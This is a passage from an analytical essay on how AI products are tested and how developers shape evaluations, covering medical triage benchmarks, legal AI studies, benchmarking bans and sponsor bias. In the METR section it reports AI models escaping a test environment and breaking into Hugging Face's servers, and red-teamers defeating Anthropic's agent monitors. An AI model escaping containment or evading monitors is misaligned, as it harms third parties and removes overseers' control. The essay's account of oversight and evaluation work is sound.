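### The Macquarie replication

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), of Macquarie University in Sydney, tested the objection more thoroughly in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. Their first results, reported in March, strongly favoured OpenAI's side. They gave five general-purpose models 17 scenarios of their own, once in an exam-style format like Mount Sinai's and once as messages a patient might type, with no restriction on the answer. Accuracy was 63.6% in the exam format and 70.1% with the natural messages.

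The asthma case showed the largest difference. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency room in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25, and Gemini 3 Flash from 6 to 25. The two Claude models scored 25 either way.

But this first study changed several things at once. The natural messages sometimes left out measurements that the exam-style ones included, and the scenarios were not Mount Sinai's. For a second study, the team used the 60 original vignettes, kept every clinical fact the same, and changed the wording and the answer format separately. They tested six models and used two AI judges to convert the free-text answers into letters.

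| Format | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's wording, one letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Free-text answers to natural messages, the format closest to the one OpenAI had defended, now did slightly worse overall than the original exam format, reversing the earlier result. On the emergencies they did much worse, with an under-triage rate close to the figure that had started the dispute. Fraile Navarro and colleagues said the second study did not support their earlier suggestion that natural interaction corrects the triage errors, and they narrowed the paper's title and conclusions.

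It is debatable whether the free-text "misses", all of which were scored C, were mistakes. For the diabetes vignette without test results, the models typically said that this looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check glucose and ketones now, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The judges recorded this as C because they scored only the main recommendation. When the same models had to answer the same message with one letter, they chose D every time. A physician who audited a small sample of 23 answers rated 20 as safe.

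The second study therefore shows that the score depends heavily on the format. But the models wrote a new response for each format, so the study cannot show how much of the change came from different advice and how much from reducing a conditional plan to one letter.

It also does not show how ChatGPT Health would have performed. The product was not available in the researchers' region, so they tested general-purpose models through APIs instead. According to Mount Sinai's log, ChatGPT Health was running on gpt-5-mini, a small version of GPT-5, whereas the Macquarie team's first study used the full GPT-5.2. The second study also used only one variant of each vignette, in which the patient was a white man with no misleading reassurance and no obstacle to care. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged only one of those four emergency prompts. The six models' 17% is therefore not evidence that they are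 safer than ChatGPT Health, which scored 51.6% on a larger set of variants.

### How much of OpenAI's objection holds up

OpenAI was right about the small number of cases. The released data show 28 failures out of 33 for asthma, as OpenAI said, and 51.6% should not be quoted as a general rate of missed emergencies. The data still show, more narrowly, that ChatGPT Health repeatedly told one kind of asthma patient to wait.

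Even that depends on whether D was the only right answer. The three Mount Sinai physicians thought so and cited guidelines, but the physician who audited the Macquarie study did not share their view of the asthma case. OpenAI did not raise this grading dispute in the post, and it may matter more than the ones OpenAI did raise. A panel of emergency doctors could settle it fairly cheaply by rating the vignettes without knowing any chatbot's answers.

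The complaint about the forced letter is partly right. The format clearly affects the score, but in the more careful study, removing it made the emergency results worse. The format also does not make every product under-triage often. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of the emergency presentations when given the same 960 prompts. It over-triaged 68.0% of the cases suitable for home care, close to ChatGPT Health's 64.8%, so it did not avoid missed emergencies simply by treating everything as more urgent. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) also required one letter in response to one message, and the chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%). This comparison is weaker because the cases were psychiatric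 and had long, complete descriptions.

People also don't normally use ChatGPT Health this way. One of the journal's referees made much the same point, and the researchers told the editors that they had no data on real use. But a more realistic test could lower the score as easily as raise it. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a randomized study in which a language model gave accurate triage advice on its own but was far less accurate when real people supplied the information. Some left out details, and some misread the reply. Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded from such evidence that their test was, if anything, lenient. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reached what seems the safer conclusion, that it is unclear whether realism would raise or lower the score, because real patients also get the chance to clarify.

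No one yet knows whether follow-up questions would have prevented the failures. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose testing this directly by writing the patient's answers in advance, letting the chatbot ask whatever it likes, and scoring its final advice. OpenAI's 80% figure covers only the question-asking step, but the company could run the full test on ChatGPT Health now.

ChatGPT Health has been updated since January. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI once again makes the case for giving ChatGPT your health records*, reported that it was rolling out to adults across the US in July. According to the trade outlet CBINEWS's *OpenAI推出ChatGPT健康功能，次日即被诉要求下架* (2026), free users now get GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users GPT-5.6 Sol. The January result may be weak evidence about either model. There is some indirect evidence of better performance. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency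 of general-purpose large language models* found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged only 4 of 50 high-risk responses to respiratory questions. That test, however, used different cases and did not evaluate ChatGPT Health. An update also does not refute a finding about the version people were using in January.

OpenAI's main objections barely affect another of the study's findings. When a 27-year-old described thoughts of taking a lot of pills, a banner linking to a suicide helpline appeared in all 16 responses if the prompt contained no laboratory results, and in none of the 16 if it contained normal ones. The chatbot had to pick a letter in both cases, so that requirement alone cannot explain the difference. A flaw that affects both sides of a comparison equally weakens the comparison much less than it weakens the absolute score. In a follow-up with more scenarios, the banner appeared for only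 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts.

### The experimenters' regress

OpenAI and Mount Sinai could in principle argue forever about whether a bad score means that the product is bad at triage or that the test is bad. People judge a test by whether it gives the right result, but they need a good test to find out what the right result is. The sociologist Harry Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress in *Changing Order* (1985).

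Collins's main example was the search for gravitational waves. Around 1970, the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected them with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. Their detectors might have been worse than Weber's, or there might have been nothing to detect. A good detector would register any waves that existed, but the physicists disagreed about whether any did. Collins argued that experiments alone could not settle such a dispute, and that reputation, persuasion and other social pressures helped to settle it.

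The philosopher Allan Franklin replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that calibration can break the circle. Weber's critics had sent pulses of known energy into their detectors and checked that the detectors picked them up. Weber's own method of analysis was worse at finding such pulses. The critics had also found ordinary errors in his work. For example, he had reported simultaneous signals from two detectors when the signals were about four hours apart. Physicists therefore had good reasons to trust the critics' detectors, and those reasons did not depend on whether gravitational waves had turned up.

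Collins answered that an artificial pulse is a fair substitute only if a real wave would affect the detector in the same way, and Weber disputed that it would. Calibration still requires assuming that the known cases resemble the disputed ones. But this assumption is narrower than the original question, and people can debate it separately.

Evaluators could check a triage test by giving it to test-takers whose ability is already known. If experienced emergency doctors answered the same prompts under the same restrictions and also chose C for the asthma patient, the test would probably be at fault. If nearly all of them chose D, the requirement to answer with a single letter would be a weak defense of the chatbot's answer. Evaluators could also include a deliberately unsafe chatbot that never recommends emergency care, to check that the test catches it.

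Mount Sinai's textbook emergencies partly calibrate its test. ChatGPT Health chose D, the emergency room, in all 128 responses, so the prompt format did not prevent it from making that recommendation. (The researchers ran these prompts on 27 January, possibly on a newer version.) But a stroke is easy to recognize, whereas the asthma case requires judging how an illness will develop, so the format could still distort the answer there. Weber's defenders might have raised a similar objection to calibrating with an artificial pulse.

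### Would the developer have accepted a good score?

To apply the symmetry check, an outsider considers whether the developer would have accepted the same test if its product had done well. Nobody can observe that directly, but a company's advertising can provide evidence. OpenEvidence, for example, advertised a perfect score on a public licensing exam before it objected that public questions had contaminated someone else's study.

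OpenAI's objections are only partly consistent with how it tests its own models. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*, reported that the company promoted its free model in June with results from its own health evaluations. CBINEWS says that OpenAI has physicians write the scenarios and scoring criteria for these evaluations. Someone who accepts good results from physician-written scenarios cannot reject bad results merely because physicians wrote the scenarios. OpenAI's objection to forcing models to answer with a letter is more consistent with its own practice. Its HealthBench test lets models answer in their own words and gives credit for seeking missing context, so the company was asking Mount Sinai for something it already rewards in its own test.

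Evaluators should face the same question. If ChatGPT Health had recommended the emergency room in all 64 emergency responses, the Mount Sinai researchers probably would not have declared it safe in emergencies based on two illnesses, and they would have been right not to. Two scenarios are enough to show that a serious failure can happen but far too few to estimate how often it does, whether the score is good or bad.

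A developer's failure on the symmetry check is a sign of bias and a reason to look at its other claims more carefully, but its objection may still be sound.

### When both sides have the numbers right

Some disputes continue even when everyone agrees on the data. In May 2016, the news organization ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The analysis used the records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants who did not reoffend. ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against Black people.

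Northpointe, the developer, replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. It pointed out that a rating meant about the same thing for both groups. Among defendants COMPAS rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Both sides drew their figures from the same records, and anyone who repeated the calculations would find both sets correct.

Researchers soon proved that no imperfect tool can satisfy both measures if the groups reoffend at different rates, except in unusual cases. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova put the reason into one equation:

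false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends, v is the share of high-risk ratings that prove right, and s is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates high risk. If two groups have the same v and s but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend and 20 of 100 in another. The tool catches 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of its high-risk ratings are right. In the first group, it correctly flags 30 people and wrongly flags 20 of the 50 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second, it correctly flags 12 and wrongly flags 8 of the 80 who do not reoffend, a rate of 10%. The developer could raise the threshold for the first group until the false positive rates matched, but then the tool would miss more of that group's reoffenders, or its high-risk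 ratings would no longer be right equally often in both groups.

In Broward County, about 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants in the analysis reoffended, so the two measures were bound to conflict. Northpointe had a commercial reason to prefer the measure by which its product looked fair. A judge has a legitimate reason to care about that measure, because she needs to know how much a high rating means. A defendant who would not have reoffended has more reason to care about ProPublica's measure, because a wrong rating may keep him in jail.

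## How can developers limit who tests their products and what gets published?

ProPublica did not need Northpointe's permission to test COMPAS, because the Broward County sheriff's office released the risk scores under Florida's public records law. Most people who want to test a chatbot do need the developer's permission, because the chatbot runs on the developer's servers and testers have to accept its terms to open an account. The developer can refuse the account, forbid benchmarking in the terms, close the account later, or offer deeper access in exchange for some control over the report. If testers publish an unwelcome report anyway, the developer can sue.

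Some of these controls have good reasons behind them, but each also affects which results the public sees.

### Refusing access: the legal research tools

Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, and its rival LexisNexis sell the databases in which most American lawyers look up cases and statutes. In 2023, both companies added AI tools that search the database and have a language model write an answer from the results. They advertised this method as nearly eliminating hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. A Thomson Reuters executive said it "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

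Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), mostly from Stanford University, tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?*. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly in advance, so that nobody could accuse them of picking the ones the tools got wrong. Some questions came from bar exams, and others concerned recently overturned cases or contained a false premise. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. It counted as accurate if it was correct and properly sourced. Refusals and unsourced answers counted as incomplete.

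Thomson Reuters refused a Stanford team's three requests for access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, the obvious product to compare with Lexis+ AI. The company was selling the tool to law firms but had not opened it to researchers generally. The team instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, which searches only the company's own practice guides and articles. *AI on Trial* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) summarized the first results on 23 May. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Ask Practical Law AI only 18%, according to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024).

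Thomson Reuters replied that the researchers had used the wrong product, and that "Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research is the right tool for this work". It also gave them the access it had refused. The team ran its questions on the Westlaw tool between 23 and 27 May, rechecked its earlier grading, and published new figures on 3 June:

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
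| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | over 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% (18% in the first release) | 62% | over 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (added in June) | 42% | 25% | 33% |

The Westlaw tool gave more accurate answers, as the company had said it would. But it also hallucinated nearly twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, which the company had called the wrong tool. One answer described the Nebraska Supreme Court reversing the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which is impossible. Length may explain part of the difference. The Westlaw tool's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 175 for Ask Practical Law AI, and a longer answer has more room for mistakes.

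Thomson Reuters had helped to create the flaw it complained about, but the researchers were also at fault. LawSites pointed out that they had used the executive's "nearly zero" remark against Ask Practical Law AI, although the remark was about the Westlaw tool. Greg Lambert, a law firm's knowledge officer who publicly criticized the choice of product, still thought the study had some merit, and said in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) that the vendors had over-promised.

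After the June results, Thomson Reuters said that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) relays the company's explanation that two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real-world questions, and a more senior lawyer settled their disagreements. Both numbers could be right, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and warned that their hallucination rate was not an estimate for everyday use. Only the companies know what lawyers usually ask, so outsiders can't check the 90% figure, just as they couldn't check Meta's 0.02% estimate.

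LexisNexis replied that its own data suggested far fewer hallucinations, that the researchers had never contacted it, and that it had released a better version in late April, after they tested the old one. But its marketing promoted the study's finding that Lexis+ AI gave accurate responses at more than three times the rate of Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product. Lexis+ AI's accuracy rate was only about one and a half times that of the Westlaw tool.

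The *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published Magesh and colleagues' paper in 2025, about a year after the test, with the same headline figures.

### Benchmarking bans and closed accounts

Database companies forbade people to publish benchmark results long before today's chatbots existed. In 1983, the computer scientist David DeWitt and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin published tests in which Oracle's database did badly. By DeWitt's account, Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, tried to get him fired. Oracle later barred its customers from disclosing benchmark results without its consent, and other companies did the same. This kind of contract term became known as a DeWitt clause.

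Some AI services now prohibit benchmarking in their terms too. Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026), in *IB²*, ran the same open model on 128 office tasks through three companies that host it. DeepInfra's version scored 26 and CoreWeave's scored 62. The researchers later found that DeepInfra accepted only four images per request, although a task could need thirteen, and that CoreWeave cut off long answers. The third company passed every technical check, but the researchers call it only "Provider P" because its terms include such a ban. Customers therefore can't find out which host passed. Stenstrom and colleagues acknowledge that nobody else could reproduce the unnamed provider's result, even in principle.

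Terms can also obstruct testing without mentioning benchmarks. LexisNexis bars automated access to its service, so Magesh and colleagues at Stanford had to paste in each question by hand. They give restricted access as one reason their sample was small. The NYU Langone researchers also had to enter questions by hand, because the clinical tools they tested offered no API. OpenAI's terms have forbidden users to bypass its safety measures, but a researcher may have to bypass those measures to check whether they work.

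It is unclear how far courts would enforce a benchmarking ban. In 2003, a New York court stopped Network Associates, the maker of McAfee antivirus software, from telling customers they needed its permission to publish reviews or benchmark results. The court objected to the deceptive wording but did not declare every such ban invalid. Even if no court enforces it, a ban can deter researchers whose university would rather not risk a lawsuit.

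Amazon's cloud business has used a milder contract term, which lets customers publish benchmarks of its services if they disclose everything needed to repeat the test and allow Amazon to benchmark their products in return. These conditions protect Amazon from sloppy comparisons and also benefit readers.

A developer can close a tester's account more quickly than it can take the tester to court. In late 2023, the film artist Reid Southen found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of stills from well-known films. Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported in January 2024 that Midjourney had closed his account, and then another he had opened to continue. They still published their findings, but a study that needs months of continuous access would be easier to stop.

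### Withdrawing a result

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, tests legal products only if their developers agree. For its *Vals Legal AI Report*, published in February 2025, developers chose which of seven tasks to enter. They could withdraw from any task, or the whole study, before publication.

Three companies withdrew from tasks in Vals's first legal AI benchmark. Harvey withdrew from a task on searching US company filings, and vLex withdrew from one on putting events in order. LexisNexis withdrew from its three remaining tasks after Vals had written the report. It said that a major upgrade had made the analysis "out-of-date and inaccurate", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). That may be true, but customers would have learned more from a dated score with a note about the upgrade than from no score. Outsiders don't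 know whether any of the withdrawn scores were bad.

To its credit, Vals AI named the three companies and the tasks. Its executive summary was less clear. It said Harvey had "opted into six out of seven tasks", but a table further down shows that Harvey entered all seven and withdrew from one. The summary also said none of the AI tools beat human lawyers at searching company filings, but only one tool, Vecflow's Oliver, was left in that task after Harvey withdrew. Oliver scored 55.2% against the lawyers' 70.1%.

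A right to withdraw can make a whole industry look better than it is. Suppose five products score 60%, 68%, 74%, 80% and 88%, an average of 74%. If the makers of the two weakest withdraw, the published average rises to about 81%, although every published score is correct.

Vals AI gave developers the same right in its next study, *VLAIR* (October 2025), which tested ChatGPT and products from three small legal companies on 200 legal research questions. The report said only that vendors who had signed up for legal research under the first study "chose not to be included". In the trade press, LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reported that vLex had agreed to take part and then withdrawn before the final results came out. A vLex spokesperson said the benchmark was not designed for enterprise tools. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis had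 not opted in and did not say why. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one unnamed "big player" had taken the test and then decided against publishing its results.

The four published products were about 80% accurate, compared with 71% for the lawyers. These results provide little evidence about the tools that most lawyers use, because the three largest platforms were missing.

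Thomson Reuters had cited the earlier study in support of its CoCounsel tool. The company's *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* calls independent benchmarking "crucial" and cites the February report as showing CoCounsel ahead of other vendors in core tasks like summarizing documents. CoCounsel did come first in summarizing, with 77.2%, but Harvey beat it in the other three tasks CoCounsel entered.

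Without a right to withdraw, large companies might have stayed out of the first study too. Rayan Krishnan of Vals compared getting everyone on board to a "diplomatic mission". But Vals also discloses that at least one participant is its customer, which gives it a commercial reason to keep participants happy. Vals could let companies withdraw only before they see their scores. That would still protect a developer whose product did not suit the test, but it would prevent developers from taking the test and then hiding a bad result.

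### Confidentiality and pre-publication review

Testers of the most advanced models often need more access than a customer account gives them, such as an unreleased model, a version without safeguards, or the company's internal logs. A developer that grants this access usually asks for a confidentiality agreement, and sometimes asks to review the report before publication. The review may only let the developer comment, for example to point out a mistake, or it may require the developer's approval, which lets the developer stop the report.

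METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR said this was not true of the other reports on its website. The disclosure was useful, but readers still could not tell what the report would have said without the review.

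In 2026, METR began working inside AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two such visits. In the first, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In the second, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Such limits affect what a report can conclude, even if the developer does not edit it.

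Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer see the report before publication and have a narrow right to remove sensitive information. The evaluator would keep control of the text and say whether any removal affects the conclusions. This seems a good compromise, though a lot depends on how the contract defines "sensitive". Adan and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which evaluators should be able to publish without anyone else's approval. METR's GPT-5 report would not meet that standard.

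### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), gives both sides' accounts.

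OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it did not say what information was involved.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that "talking to METR" was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

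These accounts are partly compatible. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something he should not, and a company can apply a real confidentiality rule more harshly to people whose views it dislikes. Outsiders can't judge between the two sides without knowing what Korbak told METR and what the rules allowed, and neither side has published that. METR had already released its detailed report in late August, so the dismissals did not prevent its publication.

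The dismissals could still affect the next investigation. The researchers fear that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals, inside and outside the company, have discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who does not know which conversation with METR led to Korbak's dismissal has a reason to say less to the next evaluator, even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing him. Written rules on what staff can tell an evaluator, agreed before the work begins, would reduce that risk.

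### Suing the researchers

X Corp., which owns the social network formerly called Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in July 2023. The center, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, had published reports saying X was failing to remove hateful posts. X said the reports had driven away advertisers and cost it tens of millions of dollars. Although the case concerned a social network, the same legal argument could apply to an AI model.

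X claimed in its lawsuit that the center had broken the company's terms of service by collecting posts automatically, and had improperly used another organization's login to a data service. It did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false, so their accuracy was never the issue in court.

In March 2024, the federal judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case, writing that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". He struck out the state-law claims by applying a California law against lawsuits that aim to silence public criticism. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

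The ruling gives researchers only limited protection. X wanted compensation for advertisers' reactions to what the center had published. A company that could show damage from the data collection itself, such as an overloaded server, might have a stronger case. The center also had to pay lawyers for months before it won, which many academics could not afford.

### Which controls do developers' reasons justify?

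Security is a strong reason to control deep access. A careless evaluator could leak customers' conversations or help a thief copy a model, so a developer can reasonably vet evaluators, make them work in its offices and check what they take away. But security does not justify forbidding ordinary customers from publishing how often a product answers correctly, because they have no special access and an error rate is of little use to a hacker.

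Protecting trade secrets justifies removing a description of how a model works from an evaluator's report, and may justify stopping rivals from training their own models on a product's answers. A benchmark score reveals much less, though it may embarrass the company more.

A tester should not publish findings that are dangerous in themselves, such as a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent. Security researchers have long dealt with this problem by reporting a flaw privately and giving the company a fixed time, often 90 days, to repair it. The deadline matters because a company that can extend the delay forever can block publication. In many cases the tester could also immediately say publicly that the safeguard failed, without explaining how.

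Evaluators make factual mistakes, and the developer is often the first to spot them. LexisNexis fairly complained that the Stanford team never contacted it. With a week's notice, it could have told the researchers about its new version, and they could have dated their claims more clearly or tested again. This is a reason to let a developer see the draft and publish a reply, but not to give it a right of approval, since a developer with a sound objection can persuade readers without one.

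None of these reasons justifies withdrawing a score just because it is disappointing. A refusal of access is harder for outsiders to judge, because a company can send the same refusal whether its support team is small or it has something to hide. Thomson Reuters granted access within days of the bad publicity, which suggests that the earlier obstacles could have been overcome.

### A safe harbour for good-faith testing

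Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that developers make two promises. Under the legal promise, developers would not sue people who test a product in good faith, protect users' privacy and follow rules for reporting what they find. Under the technical promise, they would not close these testers' accounts for such work. A developer that closed an account anyway would have to give a reason and allow an appeal to someone independent. More than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

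Software companies already make this legal promise to hackers who report security holes. When Longpre and his colleagues wrote, several AI developers did too, but only for conventional security research. Someone who broke into OpenAI's servers and reported the hole properly could have had clearer protection than someone who showed that ChatGPT gave biased advice. A follow-up paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), called for wider protection, a standard form for reporting flaws, and a center that would pass each report to every developer whose model might share the flaw.

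The most serious objection is that a criminal looking for bomb-making instructions and a researcher checking for them type the same words, so developers would react too slowly if they had to wait for proof of bad faith. Longpre and his colleagues suggested letting universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance, while still allowing people without approval to appeal afterwards. Advance approval makes the developer's job easier, but it favors established academics over people like Southen, who tested Midjourney on his own.

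Developers might also define "good faith" to suit themselves, or drop a voluntary promise after an embarrassing report, though a law would be harder to drop. A safe harbour protects only people who already have access, so it would not have let the Stanford team use the Westlaw tool.

Protections for researchers have been adopted piecemeal. The US Justice Department has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but this does not stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against a copyright exemption for research into bias and other harmful output from AI models, partly because it thought the main obstacle was companies' terms of service, which copyright law could not fix. In early 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programs for other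 companies, published a safe harbour for AI research that its customers can choose to adopt.

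## Do developers' own tests flatter their products?

Buyers have to rely on a developer's own results when outsiders cannot test the product. Outsiders who have been able to repeat a developer's test exactly have usually confirmed the published score. There is stronger evidence that developers flatter their products through choices such as which tests to run, which results to publish and how to define success.

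### Scores on a fixed public test

Epoch AI compared developers' announced scores on the science test GPQA Diamond with scores from its own runs. It took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and checked whether the two scores differed by more than chance would explain.

| Model | Announced score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
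| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 (another evaluator's score, which Mistral endorsed) | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. But its scores had standard errors of about 2 to 3 points, so it could only have detected overstatements of roughly 4 to 6 points or more. The seven scores that developers reported themselves were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's. This difference is about two questions on a 198-question test and could easily be due to chance.

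Inflating a GPQA Diamond score is also risky for a developer, because the questions are public and anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. But repeating it does not reveal flaws such as contamination, which raises the score no matter who runs the test.

Above all, agreement on one fixed test says almost nothing about the tests a developer left out. Suppose two models are equally good and each leads on five of ten benchmarks. Each developer can publish a table of the five its own model wins, and an outsider who repeats every published test will confirm both tables. (A developer can also try many private variants of a model and publish only the best score, which has caused disputes over leaderboards.)

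Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (July 2024), thought that the specific benchmark scores in AI developers' announcements were "almost always correct" but that headline comparisons often misled. For example, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. GPT-4o had reasoned step by step before answering, but the models it was compared with had not. Under the same conditions as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. The announcement also covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3 two months earlier.

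Anthropic also made a flattering comparison, setting Claude 3 Opus against the scores OpenAI had published a year earlier for the original GPT-4. The newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. Chan did not think the use of older scores was necessarily deliberate, because outsiders struggle to keep up with a rival's unannounced updates. In his own use, he still found Claude slightly better.

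### The sponsor effect in medicine

Medical researchers have measured the effect of sponsorship much more thoroughly than AI researchers have. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The company-sponsored studies found the product effective 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and reached favorable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of 100 other studies found a drug effective, about 64 of 100 company-sponsored ones would.

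The sponsored studies were about as good as the others at assigning patients randomly and reporting all their outcomes, and they were better at blinding (hiding who received which treatment), so sloppy methods did not explain the gap. However, their conclusions matched their results less often. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the bias came from something the standard quality checklists miss. A hospital that finds no fault in the methods of an AI developer's study should therefore still be a little wary of the result.

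Part of the gap could have an innocent explanation if companies mostly pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addressed this by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other under different sponsors. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across the sample, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

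Most of this effect arose because some trials were never published. The gap shrank when Oostrom included them. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, which makes disappointing ones harder to hide.

Other work has found a weaker effect. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, combined eight earlier analyses covering 2,725 trials and found no significant link between commercial funding and the size of the reported benefit. But trials whose funder had probably influenced the work exaggerated the benefit by about 12%. Nejstgaard and colleagues asked for confirmation, and a larger project has since reported preliminary figures to the Peer Review Congress, which suggest that commercially funded trials in general exaggerate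 the benefit somewhat. If the 2023 result is right, a company's control over a trial's design and reporting affects the reported benefit more than its funding does.

AI developers usually have that control when they test their own products. They can also hide a bad result far more easily than a drug company can. A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, according to Oostrom, whereas a developer can often run a benchmark in an afternoon and not report the result. No general rule requires developers to register tests in advance. The sponsor effect could well be larger in AI than in medicine, but we can't estimate how much larger from the medical figures.

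### The Epic sepsis model

A developer can also get a flattering result from the way it defines success. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection and a leading cause of death in hospitals. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to American hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

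Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital and reported an AUC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. At an alert threshold in the range Epic recommended, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all patients. About one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

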